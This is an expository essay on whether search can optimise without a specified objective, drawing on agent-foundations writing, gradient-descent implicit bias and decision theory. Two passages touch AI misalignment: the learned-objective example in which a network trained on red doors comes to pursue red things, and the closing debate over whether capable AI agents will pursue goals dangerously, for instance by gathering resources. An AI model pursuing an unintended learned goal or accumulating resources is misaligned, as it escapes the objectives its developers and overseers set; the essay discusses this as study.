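# Whether search alone can optimise without a specified objective

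## What turns a search into an optimisation?

Optimisation is the task of finding the best member of a set of possibilities. For example, a delivery firm may want the shortest route through forty addresses, and an engineer may want the lightest bridge that will carry a given load. Mathematicians, economists and computer scientists describe both problems using a set of candidates (the routes, the bridges) and a standard for comparing them (length, weight). When the best candidate is not obvious, people search by generating candidates, or having a machine generate them, and looking at the results.

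Machines can examine enormous numbers of candidates, but it is unclear whether a large enough search could also supply the standard for choosing among them. "Best" means nothing without a standard, which suggests that it could not. But natural selection produced eyes without anyone having set them as the target, and a ball released on a hillside ends up at the bottom of the valley without containing a table of heights. People mostly feel that they can recognise an optimising system, but agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it takes for a system to pursue goals) has no accepted formal definition of one, according to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail.

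Much of this disagreement is about what it takes for an objective to be present at all.

### Candidates and orderings

An ordering on a set X of candidates is a relation, "at least as good as", that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two candidates, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. An objective is the ordering itself or a function that yields one. Usually it is a function f that gives each candidate a number, and x is at least as good as y exactly when f(x) ≥ f(y). (Where smaller is better, as with the length of a route, the sign of f is reversed.) An optimum is a candidate x* for which f(x*) ≥ f(x) for every x in X.

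Under this definition, a problem can have no optimum or more than one. The whole numbers ordered by size have none, since there is always a bigger number, and in other problems several candidates tie for best.

A contest can have a winner every time and still fail to produce an ordering if the results are not transitive. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, describes a case from evolutionary biology in which one gene variant displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first. No variant is best, and Yudkowsky declines to call the endless turnover optimisation. An ordering also need not be anybody's preference. According to Dovetail's companion page *Order-theoretic optimization*, a system's states may have an order even if the system contains no optimiser, and so no one for whom one state is better than another.

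### Two hundred and fifty-six strings

Take the strings of eight bits, from 00000000 to 11111111. There are 2⁸ = 256 of them, few enough to print on one page.

If the objective is the number of ones in an eight-bit string, the only optimum is 11111111, with a score of 8. If the objective is the number of changes between neighbouring bits, there are two optima, 01010101 and 10101010. Both score 7, the maximum, because eight bits make seven neighbouring pairs. If the objective gives every string a zero, all 256 strings are optima, because none scores higher than another.

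The set stayed the same and only the objective changed. The string 11111111 ranked first on its own under the first objective, tied for last with 00000000 under the second, and tied for first with every other string under the third.

Without an objective, the program can still list all 256 strings. This search is complete, so a bigger computer would find nothing more, but the program needs another instruction to return a single string. "Return the last one" would work, but the answer would then depend on how the programmer ordered the list. It would be 11111111 if the program counted upwards and 00000000 if it counted downwards. The constant objective leaves the program in much the same position, because every string gets the same score and the result depends on how ties are broken.

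Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power puts numbers on this dependence. Count the candidates that are at least as good as the one obtained, divide by the size of the whole set, and ask how many halvings would shrink the set to that fraction. The answer is in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of the second-best outcome out of eight: two outcomes are at least that good, two eighths is a quarter, and a quarter is two halvings, so 2 bits. The same arithmetic on two of the eight-bit strings gives this:

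| String obtained | Most ones | Most changes | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11111111 | 8 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 01010101 | 0.65 bits | 7 bits | 0 bits |

So the optimisation power behind a given output can be as high as the set allows or zero, depending on the objective. Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *Measuring Optimization Power* that the formula requires an ordering and a way of measuring the size of the space. One reader of the earlier essay complained that exhaustive search will usually score highest, because the measure ignores the resources a search uses. That is a fair complaint about efficiency, but even exhaustive search scores its 8 bits only if it has an ordering with which to pick the best item from the list.

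### The search loop

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, describes the typical search algorithm as one that constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, tries again, and eventually outputs a single choice. Spelled out, the loop has four steps:

1. Propose a candidate.
2. Score it. Whatever produces the score is the evaluator.
3. Keep the candidate or drop it. The rule that decides is the selection rule.
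4. Stop and return what the rule has kept, or go back to step 1.

The objective enters at step 2, and step 3 uses it through the scores. Step 1 does not need it, because a counter that runs from 0 to 255 will propose every string, and repeated coin flips will too, given enough time. Cleverer proposers use the objective indirectly. For instance, a hill-climber proposes small changes to the best string so far, which steps 2 and 3 determine. Step 4 may or may not use the objective, since a program can stop when the score reaches 8 or after a thousand trials.

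A hill-climber starts at 00110010, flips one bit at a time and keeps a flip only if the score improves. If the score is the number of ones, five successful flips take it to 11111111. If the score is constant, no flip ever improves it, and the program will still be at 00110010 after a billion trials. If the program also accepts ties, the constant score will let it wander among the 256 strings forever, and running it longer still won't help.

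Generating candidates and testing them are separate abilities. Every chess player can test for checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that simply generates winning moves. The bare list of 256 strings has a perfect generator but no test. Demski's simplest example of selection is a filter, which lets some elements through and rejects others in a single pass. At the other extreme, if scoring takes little enough computation, a search can check every option and output the one with the highest score.

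Some things that look like optimisation do not run this loop. A heat-seeking missile flies a single trajectory and cannot try out a thousand and return the best. Demski calls this kind of process "control", as opposed to "selection", and points out that a controller may contain no explicit objective, in which case an observer has to infer one and there may be no correct one.

### Where the objective can be

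In the simplest case, a designer states the objective. A program can find the square root of two by starting from a guess x and adjusting it to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible; the objective is a line of code. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that search through possibilities for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. The paper's example of something that doesn't qualify is a bottle cap, which keeps water in but runs no search itself, though its designer did.

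An objective can also be part of a test or a selection rule, without a written score. A filter that passes only strings beginning with 1 sorts the 256 strings into two grades, the 128 that pass and the 128 that fail. A filter can also exist without anyone building it, as in natural selection, where some organisms leave more descendants than others.

Selection can even produce an explicit objective that no one stated. Hubinger and colleagues imagine programmers who train a network to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. A network that searches for red things will earn the same reward as one that searches for doors, so training may produce either. If it produces the one that searches for red things, that network will explicitly represent an objective the programmers never chose.

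An objective can also come from the way a system moves. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The ball in the valley qualifies because it still ends at the bottom if someone nudges it mid-roll. The square-root program also qualifies, since it converges on the same answer even if someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs. A tree qualifies too, because it will sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down. Billiard balls do not qualify, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap does not qualify either, because the water only stays where it was, and a molecule placed outside the bottle does not tend to go back in.

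Flint agrees with Hubinger and colleagues about the bottle cap, though for different reasons, but disagrees with them about the tree. Demski partly sides with Flint, seeing the exclusion of plants as a drawback of the stricter definition. Dovetail is willing to count even the ball in the valley, as a boring case of optimisation.

Lastly, an observer can attribute an objective to a system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, however, that anything with outputs can pass for goal-directed. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They connect this with an old result about inferring rewards from behaviour, that a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system might do. This is the constant objective again, under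 which no string can be a mistake. An observer can also choose an objective that only the system's actual behaviour satisfies. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective that assigns 1 to what the bottle cap in fact does and 0 to anything else. Similarly, each of the 256 strings is the unique optimum of the objective of being that string.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to attribute a goal only where doing so improves prediction. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, can more easily predict that it will win than predict its moves. Assuming that a rock wants to be a rock doesn't help anyone predict more than they could by knowing it is a rock. The economist Robin Hanson commented on the essay that any behaviour might count as optimising something unless one limits the preferences considered, though he added that this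 seems to cause little trouble in practice. Abel and colleagues would answer that the observer's choice of limit is itself arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof, and is most persuasive for rocks and thermostats. It seems weaker for the hill-climber, whose objective one can find in the code and edit.

### What counts as specified

Whether search can optimise without a specified objective depends on what "specified" means. If it means that a person wrote the objective down, then optimisation without one is common, at least on Flint's definition, which counts trees as optimising systems. If it includes any objective an observer can read into a system, the question becomes trivial, because every process then optimises something.

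An objective is specified if someone stated it or built it in, and implicit if nobody stated it but a test, a selection rule or the dynamics of a system still applies it. Both kinds affect the outcome. Changing the line of code that counts ones produces a different string, and reshaping the valley changes where the ball stops. An objective that exists only in an observer's description has no such effect, since redescribing a rolling rock doesn't change how it rolls. The harder question is whether search can reach an optimum when no objective, specified or implicit, is in force.

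Two claims imply that search alone cannot optimise without a specified objective. The first is that more search improves how well the result satisfies an objective but does not create the objective. A process would refute this if, given only more candidates to examine, it began to favour some of them even though no evaluator, selection rule or dynamics had distinguished them. The second is that a set of outputs has no unique optimum until something supplies a goal. A set would refute this if one of its members were best because of the set alone. The second claim makes a goal necessary for a unique optimum, but not sufficient. For example, the number of changes between neighbouring bits is a valid goal, but it leaves two outputs tied for best.

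## Is any output best before a goal is given?

An output can be best only by some standard, which may seem to require a goal. Yet some things seem to stand out without one, such as the centre of a circle or the shortest proof of a theorem. It is easiest to start with candidates that have only names, and then see what changes when they also have lengths, positions and neighbours.

### Candidates with names and nothing else

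For any candidate c, the function that scores c as 1 and every other candidate as 0, called the indicator of c, has c as its only optimum. This works for any set of candidates, finite or infinite, so being optimal under some objective doesn't distinguish one candidate from another. People sometimes have objectives like this, even though they may look contrived. For example, someone who has forgotten an eight-bit password needs the one string out of 256 that opens the lock.

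Counting leads to the same conclusion without relying on odd objectives. A strict ordering ranks the candidates with no ties. There are n choices for first place, n − 1 for second and so on, so n candidates have n! strict orderings. Any given candidate comes first in (n − 1)! of them, which is 1/n of the total. For example, three candidates have six strict orderings, ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA, and each letter comes first in two. The 256 strings have about 8.6 × 10⁵⁰⁶ orderings, and each string comes first in about 3.4 × 10⁵⁰⁴.

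Allowing ties doesn't single out a best candidate. Three candidates then have thirteen possible orderings, and each candidate is first or tied for first in six of them. Generating more candidates doesn't help either, since doubling their number halves the share of strict orderings that each one leads. The count doesn't assume that all orderings are equally likely or equally sensible. Someone may well be right to think that a few orderings matter far more than the rest, but that is a view about goals and isn't contained in the set of candidates.

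A rule that uses neither an ordering nor labels cannot pick one member from a set of two or more. Suppose such a rule returns A from the set {A, B, C}, and we then swap the labels A and B. The rule receives the same set, so it must return A again, which is now a different item. But because the rule does not depend on labels, it must also return the original item, now labelled B, and it cannot return both.

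A rule C ignores labels if C(π(S)) = π(C(S)) for every relabelling π of the set S. If π swaps the chosen member with a different one, then π(S) = S, and the equation implies that the two members are equal, which is a contradiction. A rule can avoid this contradiction by returning the whole set or by drawing at random with equal chances, but neither method ranks any member above the rest.

Rubinstein and Salant (2006) prove a related result in *A model of choice from lists*, about rules that return one item from every list. They require that splitting a list in two, choosing from each part and then choosing between the two winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. One would want the same of a search split between two computers. They prove that any rule meeting this requirement ranks the items, possibly with ties, and settles each tie by taking either the first or the last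 of the tied items in the list. The order of the list makes no difference only if the ranking has no ties. Alphabetical order is such a ranking, but it uses the items' names, so it fails the relabelling test.

### Centres, short strings and simple programs

The relabelling argument is weaker for most real sets, because their members have more than just names. Where candidates have positions or neighbours, a rule only has to be unaffected by relabellings that preserve those relations. Rotating a disc about its centre moves every point except the centre, so the rule "return the centre" meets this requirement.

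Some kinds of structure don't single out any output. Suppose two eight-bit strings are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. We can swap any two strings by flipping, in every string, the bits where those two differ. Neighbours remain neighbours after the flip, so the neighbour relation doesn't distinguish any string from the others.

Even when a structure singles out one candidate, that doesn't make the candidate better than the others unless there is a goal. The centre of a town may be the best place for a fire station and the worst place for a rubbish dump. Any ordering based on a structure can also be reversed without changing the structure. A delivery driver wants the shortest route, for example, while a runner training for a marathon may want the longest. Two people who have lost each other in a park may both do well to go to the fountain in the middle because it stands out,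 but only because their goal is to meet.

Simplicity is a harder case, because many people think a simpler theory is better whatever one wants it for. The usual formal measure of a string's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language. For any of the 256 strings, someone could design a language in which a single symbol prints that string and every other string needs a longer program, which would make the chosen string the simplest. Between two general-purpose languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other, so the choice of language matters less for very long strings. For eight-bit strings, though, the translator will usually be longer than the programs it translates. Even when the language is fixed, the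 simplest string isn't best for every purpose, since a complicated string makes a better password.

Statisticians meet the same problem when several models fit their data perfectly but disagree about new cases. Some bias has to break the tie, according to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), and a common one is to prefer the model with the smallest norm (a measure of how large its numbers are). But there are many norms, and they can favour different models. If a model has two numbers, x and y, and a single observation requires x + 2y = 1, minimising the sum of squares gives (0.2, 0.4), while minimising the sum of absolute values gives (0, 0.5).

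A candidate can, however, be best under every objective in some class. One such class contains all the objectives under which changing a 0 to a 1 always raises the score, including the number of ones, the string's value as a binary number, and any weighted count with positive weights. They rank many pairs of strings differently, but 11111111 is the only optimum under each of them. Someone who knew only that the goal belonged to this class could therefore return the right string. A complete goal is not needed in this case, but the class already contains part of the goal, namely that ones are better than zeros. If the class is widened to include every objective, it includes the indicators of the other 255 strings, each maximised only by its own string, so 11111111 is no longer best under every objective in the class.

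### Objectives with no optimum, and with many

Supplying an objective is not always enough. A constant objective leaves every candidate tied, and some objectives have no optimum at all.

A finite, non-empty set always has an optimum. A program can find it by going through the candidates once and keeping the best so far. An infinite set may have no optimum. For example, there is no largest whole number. The standard guarantee for infinite sets is that a continuous function on a compact set has both a highest and a lowest value. For points on a line or in space, "compact" means that the set includes its boundary and extends only a finite distance.

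If any of these conditions fails, a maximum may not exist. The objective f(x) = x has no maximum on the whole number line. It also has none on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because there is always a larger number still below 1. If the set includes both 0 and 1 but the objective drops to 0 at x = 1, the function is no longer continuous, and the scores get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it.

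Objectives used in practice can have no optimum. The logistic loss, which statisticians use to train classifiers, is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a prediction that is correct by a margin of z. It falls from about 0.31 at z = 1 to about 0.00005 at z = 10, but never reaches zero. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes what happens under gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes in the data, the model's weights grow without limit, but their direction settles towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. Gradient descent therefore reliably produces a useful classifier even though the objective has no optimum.

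The usual condition for uniqueness is strict convexity (or strict concavity for maximising). A function is strictly convex if a straight line drawn between any two points on its graph lies above the graph everywhere in between. Such a function cannot have two lowest points, because the point halfway between them would be lower still. Strict convexity does not ensure that a lowest point exists, since eˣ is strictly convex but keeps falling towards zero as x decreases. It is also not necessary for uniqueness, since |x| has a single minimum even though its straight sides mean it is not strictly convex.

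A function that is convex but not strictly convex may have infinitely many optima. For example, (x + y − 2)² is convex, and it reaches its minimum of zero at every point on the line x + y = 2, including (1, 1) and (2, 0).

### When the goal does not rank every pair

People often want several things at once. Suppose someone wants an eight-bit string with many ones and also many changes between neighbouring bits, and has not decided how much of one is worth how much of the other. One string is then clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. The strings that no other string beats in this way make up the Pareto set, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It has 23 members:

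| Ones | Changes | Strings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 11111111 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 10111111 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 10101111 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 10101011 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 10101010 |

The goal eliminated 233 strings, but more search will not narrow down the remaining 23. Choosing among them requires deciding how much a one is worth relative to a change. If a one is worth three times as much as a change, 11111111 scores highest. If it is worth one and a half times as much, the four strings with five ones and six changes score highest. If it is worth exactly twice as much, the 21 strings in the first four rows of the table tie for the highest score.

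The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two meanings of "best" in such cases in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997). An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Every optimal option is maximal, and when the ordering is complete, every maximal option is also optimal. When some pairs are unranked, there may be maximal options but no optimal one. All 23 strings in the table are maximal, but none is optimal, because each is worse than some other string on one of the two counts.

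Two options can be unranked without being tied. For example, 10000001 has two ones and two changes, while 11111110 has seven ones and one change. Neither is better, because the first has more changes and the second has more ones. If they were tied, a small improvement to one should make it the better option. But 11000001, with three ones and two changes, is better than 10000001 and still neither better nor worse than 11111110.

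It is disputed whether a rational person's preferences can have gaps like these. Sen argues for taking maximal choice seriously partly on practical grounds, because people may have to choose before they have finished judging. A donkey that cannot compare two piles of hay can still see that either is better than starving, so eating from either pile is a maximal choice and refusing to choose is not. Sen also points out that preferences may depend on the act of choosing, including who does it. A guest might want the last slice of cake but not want to be the person who takes it, so a list of the available slices would leave out part of what the guest's goal ranks.

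### Picking

If a goal leaves several candidates tied and only one can be returned, something other than the goal has to determine which. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discussed how people face this problem in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that they use "choosing" for cases where a person's preferences determine what they take, and "picking" for cases where the person is indifferent between the options and takes one anyway.

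Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of seemingly identical candies from which a person may take only one. It quotes Leibniz, who held that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice". People do take a candy, and Leibniz thought that perceptions too small to notice must determine the choice in such cases. The medieval philosopher al-Ghazali, who imagined a hungry man with two equally appealing dates, concluded instead that there must be a power to tell similar things apart.

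Philosophers still disagree about what happens when someone picks. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, holds that when reasons fail to single out an option, the agent falls back on some causal process unrelated to reasons. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, objects that explanations of this kind turn picking into choosing. He argues that if a ray of sunlight on one of the bowls explains why the donkey went to it, the donkey chose that bowl. This seems right if the donkey prefers sunlit food, but wrong if the sunlight merely caught its eye, since a cause of taking one bowl need not be a reason for preferring it. Stone's description at least fits computer programs well. When a program keeps the first of several tied strings, their order determines the output but has no bearing on how good the string is.

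People also adopt policies for picking. Pettigrew, in a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collection *Normal Rationality*, describes a shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup from a shelf of identical ones. The policy saves the shopper from dithering and probably takes less effort than tossing a coin. But someone who watched for a year and concluded that the shopper preferred left-hand cans would be mistaken. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser took this to refute the theory that choices reveal preferences. An observer could make the same mistake about a program that always returns 01010101 and never 10101010 when asked for the string with the most changes, since the program may simply have been counting upwards.

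### Where gradient descent stops on a flat line

Gradient descent has no rule for ties in its code, but it still ends at a particular point. On (x + y − 2)², the slope is 2(x + y − 2) in both the x and y directions, so each step adds the same amount to x and y, and x − y never changes.

If the procedure starts at (0, 0) and moves by a tenth of the slope each time, it goes to (0.4, 0.4), then (0.64, 0.64), then (0.784, 0.784). It approaches (1, 1), the only point on the line x + y = 2 where x and y are equal. If it starts at (1, −1), where x − y is 2, it goes first to (1.4, −0.6) and approaches (2, 0). Both end points have a loss of zero, so the objective gives no reason to end at one rather than the other.

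This is the simplest case of a general result. For linear models fitted by squared error, Gunasekar and colleagues show that if gradient descent reaches a minimum, it is the one closest to the starting point in straight-line distance, whatever the step size. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) states that a suitable starting point therefore leads gradient descent to any solution chosen in advance. In the example above, starting at (4, −4) leads to (5, −3).

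Changing the procedure can change the answer too. A method that adjusts one number at a time, as far as is useful, will go from (0, 0) to (2, 0) if it adjusts x first and to (0, 2) if it adjusts y first. For the earlier condition x + 2y = 1, gradient descent on the squared error starting from (1, 1) ends at (0.6, 0.2). From the same start, mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that measures distance differently, ends at (0.5, 0.25) if it uses a standard measure based on entropy. Rewriting the problem in other coordinates has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives that if each number is written as a square and gradient descent is run on the square roots from a start close to zero, the procedure tends towards the non-negative solution with the smallest sum, which here is (0, 0.5).

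These differences matter in machine learning because large models often have many settings that fit the training data perfectly. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes that a loss of zero does not determine the solution in such cases, so any explanation of why the model works must account for the algorithm and the starting point. Two settings that fit the training data equally well may differ a lot in accuracy on new data. The more accurate one is then better, but by a standard that the procedure was not using.

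### Is the tie-break itself an optimisation?

There is a good case that some output is best before a goal is given. The rule "go to the nearest minimum" ranks the minima by distance from the starting point, and it correctly predicts where gradient descent will stop. *Iterative regularization for low complexity regularizers* (2022) goes further and argues that the bias of gradient descent on such problems is "not so implicit". When gradient descent starts from zero, each step matches a step of gradient descent on a second problem, whose solution corresponds to the minimum with the smallest norm. For the line x + y = 2, this second problem is to minimise u² + 2u over a single number u, where each u corresponds to the point (−u, −u). This function is strictly convex, and its only minimum, u = −1, corresponds to (1, 1). So a run that seems to reach (1, 1) by accident is also gradient descent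 on a problem with a unique optimum.

On Flint's definition, however, an optimising system has to return to its target after a disturbance. If someone interrupts the run at (0.4, 0.4) and moves it to (0.8, 0), it will still reach the line x + y = 2, but at (1.4, 0.6), and nothing will bring it back to (1, 1). By this test the procedure optimises for being on the line, and its position along the line depends on where it has been. One could accurately describe the target as the minimum nearest to the latest position, but that target would move whenever something pushed the system, which makes it close to no target at all.

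The case is weaker for other procedures. Gunasekar and colleagues looked for similar descriptions of several of them and often found none. Natural gradient descent, which rescales its steps depending on where it is, reached different minima from the same start when the step size changed. Steepest descent generalises gradient descent to other ways of measuring distance. For some measures, it does not end at the minimum nearest to the start by that measure, even when the steps are infinitely small. The indicator of the stopping point still fits such a run, but an observer can write it down only after the run is over.

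It seems reasonable to call the tie-break an optimisation where we can predict it in advance from a stable ordering, as with gradient descent on squared error, and to call it picking elsewhere. Even where we can predict it, the ordering comes from the starting point and the way the procedure measures distance, and someone had to set both. Running the procedure for longer brings the output closer to (1, 1), but (2, 0) minimises (x + y − 2)² equally well. Someone who prefers small numbers can add a penalty to the objective, such as a tenth of x² + y². The new function is strictly convex and has a single optimum, at about (0.95, 0.95). This point is slightly off the line x + y = 2 because smaller numbers now make up for a small error in the sum.

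## Does the theory of rational choice supply the goal?

Decision theorists study what makes preferences and choices rational. If rationality ruled out enough sets of preferences, perhaps only one would remain, and a sufficiently rational agent would then have a goal that nobody had to give it. The field's best-known theorem can look like a step in that direction, because it derives a function that the agent maximises from four fairly mild conditions.

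### Preferences go in, a utility function comes out

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their proof of the theorem in 1947. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of onion pizza and a 30% chance of mushroom pizza. A certain outcome is a lottery with one entry. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out the four conditions, or axioms, roughly like this:

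- Completeness and transitivity: these are the two conditions that define any ordering, applied here to lotteries instead of candidates.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z is better than one that gives Y with probability p and otherwise Z, for any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

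An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

L is at least as good as M exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome xᵢ under L and M. Each sum is the lottery's expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by how likely they are.

To construct u for someone who likes onion pizza best, then pineapple, then mushroom, we give onion a 1 and mushroom a 0. We then ask her what chance of onion, with mushroom otherwise, would be as good as pineapple for certain. If she answers 70%, pineapple gets 0.7. We can now predict her other choices. An even chance of pineapple or mushroom has an expected utility of 0.35, and a 40% chance of onion with mushroom otherwise has 0.4, so she will prefer the second. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every number or adding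 ten to each would leave these predictions the same.

The 256 eight-bit strings form 32,640 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, but if someone satisfies the axioms, a utility function can describe their preferences over all of these with 256 numbers. Those numbers all come from the person's preferences. Someone with the opposite tastes in pizza would get 0 for onion, 0.3 for pineapple and 1 for mushroom, and would also satisfy the axioms. "Maximise expected utility" is slightly odd advice, because anyone who satisfies the axioms already does it, and anyone who violates them has no such function to maximise.

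### The agent that doesn't care

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes and all lotteries satisfies all four axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because it regards every lottery as at least as good as every other. Independence and continuity only apply when an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, so this agent cannot violate them. Its utility function is constant, so whatever it does maximises expected utility. It is therefore rational by these axioms, even though its preferences give no guidance on how to act.

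Some versions of the theory exclude this agent. The statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem that derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given, and he added an axiom requiring at least one strict preference. He needed it because a person's bets don't reveal her beliefs if she doesn't care whether she wins. But the axiom only requires the agent to prefer something to something else, so an agent that cares only about having its pizza cut into an odd number of slices would satisfy it.

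### Paying a penny to go round in a circle

The usual defence of the axioms is that violating them leaves you worse off. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. She then accepts a free swap of the pineapple for onion, and another of the onion for mushroom. She ends up with the slice she started with and one penny less.

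Philosophers call this sequence a money pump. The buyer followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (keeping the mushroom slice and the penny) was better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. Any consistent ordering of the three toppings would have prevented the loss, and Yudkowsky points out that the argument gives no reason to choose one ordering over another. She would be equally safe whether she resolved the conflict by deciding that her favourite is mushroom or onion.

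Calling her worse off also assumes a preference for having more money. Yudkowsky grants this in a footnote and suggests that anyone who objects can think of the penny as standing for the time she wasted. But wasted time is only a loss to someone who had another use for it. If she had been trying to get rid of her small change, the trades would have helped her, and the agent that doesn't care about anything could keep repeating them without losing anything it wanted.

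Yudkowsky's more elaborate examples work in the same way. A hospital administrator with $100 million to spend wants to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, while turning down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. To save the most lives, he has to behave as though he put a consistent price on a life, apart from complications when an option is too big for the remaining budget. This result is useful and rather surprising, since he may find pricing a life repugnant. But it follows from his wish to save lives, and Yudkowsky says that pure logic doesn't prove he must have that wish.

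### Two cents for a switch

The case for independence is more contentious. In a version of the economist Maurice Allais's problem, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If u($0) is 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

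Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump too. A coin toss decides whether you play or get nothing, and a switch determines whether playing gives you the certain $1 million (A) or the 90% chance of $5 million (B). Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin lands in your favour, A is a certain $1 million again, and you pay another penny to switch back.

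You can become consistent by preferring either the million both times or the gamble both times. According to Yudkowsky, the right choice depends on whether the extra $4 million would improve your life at least a ninth as much as the first million. The axiom requires you to make this comparison, but the result depends on your own judgement of what the money is worth to you.

You can also keep both preferences and avoid the second payment by making a plan before the toss and sticking to it. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that rejecting independence makes an agent neither irrational nor exploitable. It draws support from updateless decision theory, in which agents follow the policy that looked best before they learned how things turned out. It also recommends ergodicity economics, which derives the way to evaluate a gamble from how the agent's wealth changes over time, instead of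 starting with a utility function.

The dynamics of a bet can determine how someone with a given goal should evaluate it, but they don't supply the goal. Suppose a bet multiplies your wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. On average it multiplies your wealth by 1.05, which makes a single bet look attractive. But one head and one tail together multiply your wealth by 0.9, so if you keep betting everything, you will almost certainly end up with next to nothing. Someone who wants to get rich over many rounds should therefore go by the growth rate and refuse the bet. By the same calculation, someone who wants to give up all their possessions should accept it.

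### A utility function for twitching

Yudkowsky's essay and others like it have led to a long dispute about advanced AI. Defenders of coherence arguments claim that a sufficiently capable agent will avoid dominated strategies, so it will behave as if it maximises some expected utility. Many conclude from this that it will pursue goals in a recognisable and possibly dangerous way, for instance by gathering resources.

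In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah objects to this last step. For any policy, meaning a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history of the world, we can define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then scores 1 at every step and no other policy scores more, so the agent perfectly maximises U whatever it does. This extends to whole histories the objective that a bottle cap perfectly optimises. Even the pizza buyer who pays to trade in a circle is optimal if her utility function rewards exactly those swaps. Shah adds that when every action has a known result, the axioms about mixing probabilities do not apply, and the theorem requires little more than a transitive ranking.

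Whether an agent is consistent depends on what its preferences may be about. If they may only be about how the world is at a given moment, it can't consistently pay to go to Paris and then pay to come home, though people do this without regret. If they may be about entire histories, any behaviour is consistent. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers preferences over outcomes in a world without chance. A policy reveals a preference for an outcome by bringing it about when it could have brought about another. If these preferences never form a cycle, one can order the outcomes so that each preferred outcome comes later, and use an outcome's position as its value. The policy is optimal for that value function. But the values come from the policy, and the proof fails once the agent is uncertain which state it is in.

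### The pull towards consistency

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's construction but thinks people conclude too much from it. The construction proves that coherence rules out no behaviour. Coherence could still make some behaviour much more likely, which is what matters to someone predicting what AI systems will do.

Her other objection is that an observer's ability to rationalise some behaviour doesn't make the agent coherent. She imagines a creature called Alex that twitches on the ground. There is a utility function under which each twitch is perfect, but if Alex wants other things and can notice that twitching doesn't get them, it has a reason to change. Similarly, suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, one because they are enjoying themselves and the other because they can't agree whether to go to the mountains or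 the sea. The couples behave identically for now, but probably only the second will drive off.

Her more realistic example is a shopping assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The customer now pays $6 for a membership without the mornings. The assistant probably wants its customer to have both a good membership and money, but weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next. This is far more likely than that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals. If so, the assistant or its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

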